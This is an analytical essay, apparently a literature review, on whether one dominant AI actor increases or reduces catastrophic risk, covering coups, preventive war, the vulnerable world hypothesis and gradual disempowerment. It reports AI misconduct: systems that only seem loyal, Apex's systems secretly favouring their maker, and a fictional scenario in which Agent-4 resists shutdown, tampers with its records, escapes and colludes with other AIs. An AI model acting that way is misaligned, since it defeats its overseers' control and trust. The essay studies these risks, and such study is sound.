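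Only some of these risks require a dominant AI actor. A head of state could demand loyal robots from any of ten competing suppliers, but secret loyalties and exclusive access depend much more on the gap between the leading AI project and its competitors. Forethought considers the risk significantly higher with a single frontier project, though still serious with several.

Dominance also changes what happens after a coup. If the plotters control one country among equals, other countries may be able to stop them from making their rule permanent. That check disappears if the country is far ahead of the rest in AI.

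AI workers don't have to be obedient. Developers could train them to refuse illegal orders, and a robot that reliably refused would be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript. Forethought thinks countermeasures could reduce the risk to very low levels if work on them starts now. But the people who decide how to train these systems may be the people the systems ought to disobey. Rules against misuse would therefore have to come from someone able to enforce them against the leader, and dominance makes that enforcement difficult.

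Fear of misalignment might also deter plotters, since an AI strong enough to overthrow a government could keep the power for itself. But it deters them only if the misalignment is visible. If the AI systems merely appear loyal, an attempt to seize power can end with the plotters losing control to the AI.

Developers share some of these concerns. *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026) reports an August interview in which OpenAI's chief executive worried that a handful of companies or people would end up controlling AI and nobody else would have a say. Altman thought fear of AI escaping human control could help bring this about, because frightened people might give up a lot of liberty for safety.

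Wheatley took the remark as a dig at Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has called for more government regulation. Altman had a competitor to criticise, and OpenAI keeps its own most powerful models closed. The interview shows that the head of a leading developer will name the danger in public, but it is weak evidence of how likely the danger is.

A tiny group could seize power and rule permanently, and this possible catastrophe adds to both kinds of hazard. 80,000 Hours warns that during the rise to dominance, people who believe others are about to take control may scramble to take it first. The opportunity to seize power remains after one actor becomes dominant. An untrustworthy chief executive or president can succeed a trustworthy one and inherit the same AI workforce, so the risk accumulates each year until somebody removes the opportunity or uses it.

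### Mistakes that nobody outside can correct

A dominant actor could be honest, well-meaning and wrong. Today, when someone makes a large mistake, an outsider usually wants to expose it. Journalists and scientists publish the evidence, customers go to a competitor, voters throw out the government, and a country that chose a bad policy can see its neighbours doing better. These checks depend on outsiders having information and some power of their own.

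A scenario from 80,000 Hours shows how both could disappear without a coup. In it, the American government puts all AI development under a council of officials and company executives. One company, Apex, supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and another developer, but the proposal fails after the council's economic models predict that China will overtake America and the economy will collapse.

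Apex's systems have been quietly favouring Apex, but less advanced models can't detect it. Citizens who ask their AI assistants about the merger hear persuasive arguments for it, because the assistants come from the same two companies. The president still has legal authority over the merger, but has no independent way to check the forecast.

These mistakes could be moral as well as technical. 80,000 Hours asks what would have happened if the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. People overcame some of those blind spots because dissenters lived differently and eventually won the argument. A dominant actor might impose its present views, and a global one would have no foreign rival to threaten its rule.

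A made-up calculation shows how much this could matter over a long period. Suppose that each year there is a 1 percent chance of a mistake that would cause a catastrophe unless someone corrected it. Suppose also that nobody corrects such mistakes under a dominant actor, while in a world of rivals outsiders correct nine out of ten in time, which lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe to 0.1 percent. Over a century, the chance of catastrophe is about 63 percent under the dominant actor and just under 10 percent among rivals.

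The hazard multiplier of 10 in this example comes entirely from the assumption that outsiders catch nine mistakes in ten. If they catch only half, the multiplier is 2. Nobody knows the real proportion, but it is presumably lower for mistakes that kill everyone quickly, because outsiders can correct a mistake only if they survive it and have time to act.

Rivals may also be poor at correcting errors they share. If every developer overestimates the same safety test, competition won't reveal the problem, and it may even put the one company that stops to check at a disadvantage. 80,000 Hours allows that rulers who cared about getting things right might encourage more moral reflection than the world would otherwise have, although they would draw on a narrower range of experience. A dominant democracy could keep its courts, universities and opposition parties, which would still correct some of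 its errors, but only as long as it tolerated them.

Even if there are several powerful states, they might not be able to correct one another. AI might let governments bind themselves permanently to an agreement. 80,000 Hours mentions that a regime could then use threats to make others promise never to interfere with it. That regime would be as safe from outside correction as if it ruled the world.

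Lost error correction is almost purely a state hazard, since it does no harm when the leader first becomes dominant and gets worse the longer the leader stays dominant. It can lead to any of the three catastrophes. A missed flaw in an AI system could cause extinction or loss of control, and a bad political decision could lead to permanent rule by a few.

### War to stop the leader

A country that expects a rival to dominate it may attack while it still can. Hendrycks and colleagues give two examples of people considering such an attack over nuclear weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place, so the examples show that the temptation is real but that governments can resist it.

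The danger depends on the kind of lead the rival is about to gain. An AI cyberweapon that could wreck a country's power grid would be a huge advantage, but the victim could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish this from a "strategic monopoly", which would take away the victim's ability to retaliate. AI might find every hidden submarine and mobile missile launcher, for example, or make missile defence nearly perfect. A government that saw this coming would have to act before its deterrent stopped working.

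Katzke and Futerman use this reasoning against people who want the United States to race for superintelligence. The case for racing assumes that the first country to build it will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. But if both assumptions are true, China and Russia have to see an American project as a threat to their survival. They might risk a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, using hacking or conventional weapons, in the hope that America would not respond with nuclear weapons. They would be more tempted to attack if they thought they could contain the conflict.

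The leader could avoid this risk if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence would mean, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to work in secret, but it would have to hide enormous amounts of electricity, chips and construction, along with the movements of well-known researchers. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win the race themselves. That requires a very close race, in which the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

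Better security doesn't solve the problem. It can stop spies from stealing the leader's models and erasing its lead, but that leaves rivals with fewer alternatives to force. A state might also start a war to gain the advantage for itself. Burdette and Demelash consider both this motive and the wish to deny a rival the advantage in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In either case, Taiwan is a possible battleground because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

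Hendrycks and colleagues want to turn the threat of attack into a source of stability. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any state that makes a bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Their example of an escalation ladder has these rungs:

- spying on the developer's staff, communications and buildings
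- covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run so that the model turns out badly
- open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them
- physical strikes on those data centres and power plants
- wider hostilities, including threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI

They believe this situation already exists, because sabotage is easy compared with defence. A developer could put its data centre deep underground, but building it would take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still get at it. To keep the standoff from turning into a war, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on the escalation ladder in advance, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial ones.

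If this worked, the danger of preventive attack would discourage anyone from seeking dominance. Critics doubt that it would work for long. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper that shares two authors with *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argues that deterrence would probably slow AI progress but not stop it permanently. If developers learned to protect themselves against hacking and other sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left, and the situation would become dangerously unstable. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a response to the proposal, recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats.

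Rendall and colleagues also observe that AI capability can't be counted the way satellites could count missile silos during the Cold War, and that existing tests of it are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same project and disagree about whether it had crossed a threshold. One government might attack a harmless project, or both might go to war expecting to win.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a government would start such a war at present. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not destroy the rival's programme. The two leading countries in AI both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either risking nuclear war over activity that looks harmless. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, also thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence.

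These reasons would weaken if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. Rendall and colleagues compare this with the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war. So the danger is probably low while the race is close and progress looks ordinary, but would rise sharply if one side seemed about to win.

Preventive war is a step hazard, because the risk arises as the leader approaches dominance and mostly disappears once the leader is secure. A hazard multiplier that only compared a secure leader with a world of rivals would leave out this risk. Preventive war would lead to catastrophe through nuclear escalation, which could end in extinction. But even a war that killed hundreds of millions of people would not necessarily lead to any of the three catastrophes, so only some preventive wars would count toward the risk.

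A leader that escapes attack still has to keep control of its AI and then avoid being taken over from within. Katzke and Futerman treat these as three successive barriers. They don't estimate the chance of getting past each one, but if a country had an 80 percent chance at each barrier, it would have a 51 percent chance of getting past all three. At 95 percent each, the overall chance would be 86 percent.

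A government may race anyway. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, and that holding back carries a 20 percent chance that China will build it, an outcome it considers just as bad. A government concerned only with national survival would choose the 10 percent risk. Inspections that cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5 percent would reverse that choice.

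Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as it believes the other will. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice if the rival has more than a one in nine chance of doing the same.

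The result depends heavily on how bad it would be to win. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a government would hold back only if it were more than 50 percent confident that its rival would too. If racing alone were worth more than 10, the government would race even against a rival it trusted completely. People who expect a secure leader to prevent wars, races and misuse would put a high value on winning.

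## The view that dominance lowers the risk

Some dangers exist only because there are many actors. Rival powers can go to war, a small group can misuse a technology someone else invented, and a developer struggling to catch up can cause an accident that the leader would have avoided. An actor strong enough to overrule everyone else might prevent all of these. Bostrom developed several of the arguments for this view, though he doesn't claim they settle whether a single dominant power would be good.

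### Problems that rivals struggle to solve

In an arms race, each country would be safer if both had fewer weapons, but neither wants to disarm first, so both keep building. This is expensive even if they never go to war. A singleton would have no rival to arm against, whereas Bostrom argued in his 2005 essay on singletons that such problems may be unsolvable in a world of many independent powers.

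Bostrom's best evidence in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is the Cold War. He points out that both superpowers lived with the threat of nuclear annihilation for decades. Scrapping most of their weapons would have made them safer and could have saved more than ten trillion dollars, yet they managed only limited disarmament. President Kennedy thought the Cuban missile crisis had between a one-in-three and a one-in-two chance of leading to nuclear war, but the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller held that the risk was always very low. If they are right, rivals can coexist more safely than Bostrom's argument assumes.

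Competition can also do harm without weapons, because whatever spreads fastest tends to win, whether or not people value it. For instance, companies that put every resource into growth might gradually replace companies that treat people well. Bostrom thinks a singleton could change which behaviour succeeds and so steer evolution away from a terrible outcome. It could also prevent a race to colonise space. In a model of such a race by the economist Robin Hanson, rival settlers use up resources that everyone could have shared.

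Bostrom also lists a coordination problem in which one actor gains a decisive technological lead, perhaps through superintelligence, and uses it to harm everyone else or take most of the world's resources. He suggests that a singleton created beforehand could share the benefits more equally. This part of his argument supports a world order set up in advance and counts against dominance by whichever company or country wins the race.

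His main objection to his own argument is that a singleton makes all of civilisation depend on one system. People can leave a country that adopts a ruinous system, but under a singleton they would have nowhere else to go. A good singleton might make up for this by deliberately keeping many different societies within its borders, though a bad one would have little reason to do so.

### The urn of inventions

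Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis gives a more urgent reason to want somebody in control. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one mainly through luck.

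Nuclear weapons could have been such a technology. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Making a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines a world in which a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass were enough. In that world, governments could have closed physics departments and confiscated glass, but somebody would have rediscovered the method, and enough people would have used it to destroy many cities.

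The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everybody opposes. No institution can reliably solve global problems when vital national interests are at stake. People have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

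He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable:

- **Easy destruction (type 1).** Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction. If one person in a million would use such a weapon, that is about 8,000 people worldwide.
- **Dangerous incentives for the powerful (type 2a).** A few strong actors gain a reason to do something devastating. If submarines had been easy to track during the Cold War, for example, each side might have struck first for fear of losing its own missiles.
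- **Small harms that add up (type 2b).** Huge numbers of people each benefit from doing slight damage. Bostrom's example is a climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions would warm the planet by 15 or 20°C.
- **Hidden danger (type 0).** Well-meaning people use a technology that turns out to be far more dangerous than they believed. In a 1954 American nuclear test, scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium.

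AI could create more than one of these types of vulnerability. A model that helped amateurs make a pandemic virus would create type 1. Bostrom's own AI example is type 2a, a race to build superintelligence in which the leader must launch an unsafe system or lose its lead to a rival who will take greater risks.

A dominant actor would help least with hidden dangers, since by definition even perfectly coordinated people would go ahead with the technology. A more cautious developer might find the flaw in time, but Bostrom notes that this achieves little if less cautious developers then get it too. A dominant actor could prevent that by keeping the technology from them.

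Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. His threshold for devastation is the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. A world could therefore be vulnerable in this sense and still face only a small risk of extinction.

### What prevention would cost

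Bostrom considers four ways to protect a vulnerable world and expects only limited help from two of them. Stopping all technological development is unrealistic, and permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. People could still try to delay the most dangerous inventions and speed up protective ones. Changing people's motives would do little if destruction were easy, because a handful of attackers may be enough. He guesses that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation would cut this type of risk by only 5 or 10 percent.

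That leaves extremely effective policing and strong global governance. To show what the policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and sends anything suspicious to an official, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. If the price fell to about $140 per person a year, watching everyone on Earth would cost less than 1 percent of world output.

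The system might also have to exist before anyone knew of a specific threat, because building it would take years and a dangerous discovery could spread online within days.

Preventing wars between governments takes an authority above the states. Policing at home would not stop these wars and might make them worse. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were very good at taxing and conscripting their own people. Both domestic policing and an authority above the states would be necessary against a virus that one person could use to kill billions, since a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would leave everyone exposed.

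Bostrom says that, as far as the hypothesis goes, it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose protection on the rest of the world in an emergency. A strong international institution could also do this, but only if countries agreed in time.

The same surveillance could make a tyranny permanent. Rulers could find dissidents before they organised, and people who knew they were always watched might stop expressing unpopular opinions. Even if its builders left the system switched off, the next government could use it. Bostrom accepts these dangers and leaves open whether the protection is worth them. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critical response to his paper, stresses that people often misread Bostrom, who claims that mass surveillance would be necessary only if a particular kind of black ball turned up.

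Bostrom suggests designing the system so that it works only with the permission of several independent parties. It could also hide faces and names until investigators needed them. These safeguards would work much better where power is already divided, because an actor that nobody can check could replace the people whose permission it needs.

The case for dominance is strongest if mass destruction could realistically become easy and no narrower defence would work. Bostrom himself recommends starting with narrower measures in biology that don't require a dominant power, such as background checks for laboratory staff and limiting made-to-order DNA to a few closely monitored companies.

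### One bad decision among many actors

Even if everyone means well, having more actors can make a harmful decision more likely. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia because he wanted to hunt them and expected them to do little harm. Many other people could have released rabbits but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

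Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They imagine several actors who can each take some step, such as publishing dangerous research. All of them want what is best for the world, but each must estimate whether the step would do more good than harm. If the step is harmful on balance, the actor who most underestimates the harm decides the outcome for everybody.

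Suppose each actor has a probability p of wrongly going ahead. The chance that one actor holds back is 1 − p. If n actors decide independently, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 1 percent, the chance of at least one mistake is 3.0 percent for three actors and 9.6 percent for ten. The last two columns below show the chance when the actors' judgements are less independent.

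| Actors able to take the step | All judge independently | Half the time, all share one judgement | All always share one judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 5.3% | 1.0% |

If every actor relies on the same flawed safety test, they will all go ahead or all hold back, so extra actors add nothing to the risk. Shared methods therefore weaken the curse, just as they weaken Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's case for having several AI systems, and the independent column probably overstates the curse for AI developers.

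The formula also assumes that all n actors can take the step. If ten companies build AI but only one has a system capable of some dangerous action, then n is 1 for that action. That number rises as the others catch up, and could rise very quickly if somebody released the model's weights.

When both assumptions hold, the effect is large. Ten independent actors have ten times the cumulative hazard of one, so replacing them with one equally careful actor would give a hazard multiplier of 0.1 for this danger. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, a single actor has about a 16 percent chance of wrongly taking a step that is harmful but hard to judge. With four actors, the chance that at least one of them takes it is about 50 percent.

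But the one remaining actor has to be as careful as each of the ten was. If its chance of error were 9.6 percent instead of 1 percent, the advantage would disappear. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a deliberately silly rule under which only the tallest person may decide. This rule removes the curse, but it gives no protection if that person has poor judgement.

A dominant actor's mistakes may also be bigger. If ten companies each supply AI to a tenth of the world's hospitals, a faulty update from one company disrupts a tenth of them, while the same fault at a sole supplier disrupts them all. An actor's size matters less for actions that would harm everyone no matter who took them, such as releasing a pandemic virus. The curse is therefore the strongest argument for dominance when any single actor could already cause a global disaster.

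Rivals can also avoid the unilateralist's curse without giving one of them control. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists paused research that combined DNA from different organisms until they agreed on safety rules at a conference the following year. Actors could also decide by majority vote, or each could hold back unless the benefits looked well above zero. Each of these approaches would work only if everyone complied, and a dominant actor could enforce compliance.

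The unilateralist's curse can work in reverse when a plan needs everyone's consent, because one party's mistake can block a good plan. If each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly vetoing a useful resolution, the chance of at least one veto would be 41 percent. A dominant actor could go ahead without unanimous agreement, whether its plan was good or bad.

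One objection is that people acting alone have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, even though most colleagues with access presumably thought nobody should. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends this kind of independence more generally. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a vote that included outsiders might have supported Ellsberg. A dominant actor that could block every unauthorised step would also block leaks about its own mistakes.

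### Time to be careful

A developer with rivals close behind risks losing its lead whenever it stops to run more tests. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Miles Brundage warned in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that rapid development was driving companies to cut corners, which could lead to accidents, misuse or war.

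A leader without close rivals could spend time and money on safety without losing its position. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that speeding up American AI could reduce racing later. If the United States were further ahead of China, it could pause for longer between human-level AI and superintelligence, when safety work would be especially valuable.

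In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to improve alignment. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but researchers can now study deception and other failures in capable models.

No company has a lead that long. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes a passage from November in which Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A one-year delay would use up that lead. Without an international agreement, only a developer much further ahead than anyone is now could take the time Amodei wants and still be in front.

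Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, explains why a careful developer may keep going anyway. Suppose things have an 80 percent chance of going well if that developer builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60 percent chance if a competitor does. Stopping alone then lowers the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. With no competitor, the developer could wait until its own chance had risen to, say, 90 percent, so dominance would lead it to make a safer choice without any change in its values.

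Slack allows a developer to be careful but doesn't give it a reason to be. A leader might spend the time on new products or weapons. It might also have good reasons to be impatient. Amodei's father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure within the next few years, and anyone with that experience would feel some urgency even without a rival.

Competition creates some motives for safety that a sole developer would lack. Rivals examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how Amodei asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join. By his account, those companies then became more interested in the practices. Amodei has an interest in presenting his company as a good influence, but the mechanism is plausible, and it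 works only if there are other companies.

Anthropic has used some of its slack for safety. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 technical staff to safety-related projects. A company in a close race can evidently choose to be more careful than competition requires. But the benefit may be small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a model in which the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, since other research continues.

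Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far more than America's lead over China allows. If he is right, a modest lead adds very little safety, and the choice is between an international agreement to slow down and a leader so far ahead that nobody could catch it for years.

Trying to create that leader could use up the slack before the leader exists. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) points out that developers racing to build the singleton can't easily tell how much safety they must give up to win. Forethought adds that China might respond to a single Western project by speeding up its own. A project that politicians had justified as a way to beat China might also be hard to stop at the crucial moment. Forethought tentatively concludes that merging the Western projects would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

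### Dangers that would remain

A secure dominant actor could greatly reduce the danger of war between rivals, because nobody else would have a realistic chance of winning. It could also reduce misuse by keeping dangerous models away from small groups, and prevent accidents by stopping developers that trail it from building unsafe systems. All of this depends on the actor choosing to use its power this way. A company that dominated AI but had no interest in policing the world might leave most of these dangers in place.

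The leader would remain dangerous to everyone else. Its AI could still be misaligned, its rulers could seize power, and it could overlook a hidden danger in a new technology. Of the claimed benefits of dominance, only slack would help much with misalignment inside the leading project, because solving coordination problems and preventing misuse don't make the leader's own AI safer. A war could also still break out during the leader's rise.

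These remaining dangers limit how much dominance can help. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 80 percent of the hazard in a world of rivals comes from war, misuse and accidents by followers, and 20 percent from the developer that would become dominant. If dominance eliminated the first group and changed nothing else, the hazard multiplier would be 0.2. If the leader's hazard also became five times as large because nobody could correct its mistakes, the multiplier would be back to 1.

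## The view that it depends on who dominates and under what checks

Some researchers think it is a mistake to compare one dominant actor with several, as the cases for and against dominance both do. Having ten leading AI developers would not prevent a catastrophe if people lost control of all ten developers' systems, and a single leader might be fairly safe if courts, voters or foreign partners could still restrain it.

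The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made this point about AI systems in 2022. In his view, the key risk is that nearly all humans permanently lose power, whether to one AI system or to many. He likens people in that situation to chimpanzees, which have very little power compared with humans even though no single person or institution rules the world.

Carlsmith thinks humanity's position would be tenuous if basically all the most capable AI systems sought power in ways nobody intended and also drove most scientific and economic growth. This could happen even with many evenly matched systems. But he thinks the speed of AI progress and whether one system gets far ahead still matter, partly because fast progress leaves people less time to correct mistakes.

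### AI systems that make a deal

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* is a fictional scenario about a close AI race. Three American companies are about a month apart, and a Chinese company is six months behind. The leading American company builds an AI researcher called Agent-4, which secretly has goals of its own. Agent-4 expects its developers to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. The Chinese company's best AI is also misaligned. It works with the stolen copy and becomes a much stronger system, Deep-2.

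A whistleblower then leaks evidence against Agent-4. The US government orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, a mostly aligned system from a rival company, to test each other. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is misaligned. But Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and throws suspicion on Elara-3, and the human scientists can't tell which to believe.

The president has Agent-4 shut down anyway, but copies have already escaped. Agent-4 publishes itself on the internet and offers its help to dozens of governments. More than a dozen accept, largely because they fear American domination if they refuse. Many of them let it control drones and missiles.

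Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimate that they have only a 10 percent chance of taking over by force, so they offer Elara-3 a deal. Deep-2 will get half of outer space and Agent-4 a quarter. Elara-3 will look after the last quarter for the United States and its allies. The White House agrees. The three systems design a fourth, Consensus-1, which openly enforces an arms control treaty and secretly enforces the deal.

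People weaken their position long before the deal, because they can't judge the tests and frightened governments then arm the system that most threatens them. They also do badly in the bargain itself, and most governments never learn what they have given away. The misaligned systems' 10 percent chance of winning everything is worth a tenth of everything on average, but they get three-quarters because they are more willing than people are to risk destruction.

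The scenario starts with four competing companies and ends with one AI enforcing an agreement on everyone, which is close to a singleton. Humanity survives and prospers but permanently loses three-quarters of space, so whether this is a catastrophe depends on whether that loss counts as one.

A story like this can show how a deal might happen but not that one is likely. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project finds the events a bit too fast and too optimistic. He thinks the United States might have kept racing and won, or there might have been a third world war.

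Cotra describes a simpler version of the danger, in which the AI systems running the American and Chinese militaries are both misaligned and might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if the systems want different things. Shared training methods make it more likely that both would be misaligned at once.

A variety of systems could still help people, provided the aligned ones can hold off the misaligned ones. In the AI Futures Project scenario, aligned systems have two advantages: the evidence supports them, and people who recognise this can give them more computing power. Misaligned systems can exploit any field where attack is easier than defence, and they don't have to ask permission before acting.

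Competition also pushes companies to release powerful models sooner, so the public sees what the models can do. In the scenario, one company's AI removes a safety check from hospital software and four patients die. The public outcry later helps produce a much stronger government response. The country devotes 20 percent of its AI computing power to alignment and control, compared with the 3 percent that the leading company had devoted. This hopeful turn partly reflects the views of the scenario's writer, who is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the project's team.

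### An economy that drifts away from people

People could also lose control without any AI system plotting against them. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a hypothetical "production web", in which software first advises managers and eventually does nearly all of their work. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies, in industries such as mining and construction, begin to trade mainly with each other, and within a few years they hardly need human workers.

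These companies still sell people cheap goods, so harm is hard to prove in court. Regulators can't follow the companies' transactions. By the time everybody agrees that the companies no longer serve human interests, people depend on them too much to shut them down. The companies eventually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen.

Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another, the banks automate to keep up. All of them end the same way because competition rewards whoever automates next. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, where the others keep going if one person wanders off, no matter who is in front. Fixing one company's AI may have just as little effect, so Critch also wants to reduce the competitive pressure.

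The story is weak at the step from automation to disaster. A company with aligned AI could automate completely, trade as efficiently as its rivals and still spend the profits on whatever its human shareholders wanted. Those shareholders need oxygen, so they would have a reason to protect it. Disaster requires either that the companies are misaligned or that their owners fail to agree on protecting shared resources. Governments have long experience with such disagreements, though in one of Critch's versions countries with strict rules fall behind countries with loose ones.

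Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that owners and voters might lose their influence even if no AI system sought power. Economies and governments now serve people partly because they can't function without them. About 60 percent of American GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent. If AI did the work, most people would lose the income that makes companies care what they want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would also have less reason to listen to its citizens.

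Each loss makes the others harder to reverse. Voters might try to protect jobs by law, but companies that gained from automation could spend their new wealth on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this process.

They distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder case, people are rich but have little say over the economy. In the worse case, they can't afford basic necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. If permanent, either would count as a loss of human control, but only the second threatens extinction. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of loss as unintentional and caused by many agents. It would therefore be hard to prevent through measures at any one developer, and much of the effort would have to go into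 shaping how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that these accounts include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People notice what is happening to them and act on what they expect. A bank can fail simply because its customers believe it will, and workers who believe AI will take their livelihoods may organise long before it does. Carlsmith mentions some technologies that people have already held back from, including human cloning and, in countries such as the United States, nuclear power.

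Jedlička doesn't find this entirely reassuring, because the backlash could cause a major social conflict. Resistance would also have to come early, before AI had taken over the work and made strikes ineffective.

Dominance would solve only part of this problem. A dominant actor could keep people in work and consult them without being overtaken by a rival for doing so. But it would not need their labour any more than competing companies would, so whether it listened to them would depend on its values and on whatever could still force it to.

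### What can restrain different dominant actors

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* divides the danger into three parts: an actor acquires power, uses it to disempower most people, and then entrenches itself so that nobody can reverse the result. Dominance is only the first part, and the chance that the other two follow depends on who the dominant actor is and who can still check its power.

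| Dominant actor | What could restrain it | How the restraint could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Its government, its board and customers who can leave | The government depends on the company's AI, or the chief executive ignores the board |
| Elected government | Courts, voters and officials who refuse illegal orders | AI systems loyal to the head of government replace the officials |
| Autocracy | Generals and senior officials whose support the ruler needs | AI does their jobs, so the ruler no longer needs them |
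| Coalition of governments | Members that can block decisions or switch off data centres | One member seizes the project, or the members collude |
| Misaligned AI system | Other AI systems and people's control of chips and electricity | The other systems make a deal with it, or it gains control of the infrastructure |

An elected government starts with more restraints than an autocracy, but many of those restraints depend on people whom AI could replace. If it did, the government could become more like an autocracy without changing its constitution.

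### One Western project or several

Governments may have to decide whether to merge the West's leading AI projects into one. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Forethought considers security as well as racing and power. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and could use the government's best defences, which would make its models harder to steal. It would also be a more valuable target, so it might attract more serious attacks before the defences were ready. The government could instead require strong security at several companies.

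The effect on power is clearer. There is only one president, so a single project would probably work very closely with the White House, and there would be fewer independent centres of power. Competing companies have a strong incentive to sell better models to more people at lower prices, but a single project could keep its best models to itself, leaving everyone else weaker by comparison.

Good design could reduce these dangers. The government might let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. It could also ban the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. Forethought doubts that such rules would last, because a project with enormous power could ignore them. A company with rivals has to sell its products to survive, whereas a monopoly sells them only as long as the policy lasts. This is a problem for the idea that the number of developers doesn't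 matter, since independent developers are one of the checks.

Forethought's tentative case against a merger also depends on how likely misalignment is. Its researchers put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10 percent, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. The made-up figures below show why this matters. In them, a merger cuts the risk of losing control to AI by a quarter but doubles the risk of permanent rule by a few people, from 5 to 10 percent. For simplicity, the totals add the two risks.

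| Risk of losing control with several projects | Total risk with several projects | Total risk after a merger |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 13% | 16% |
| 20% | 25% | 25% |
| 40% | 45% | 40% |

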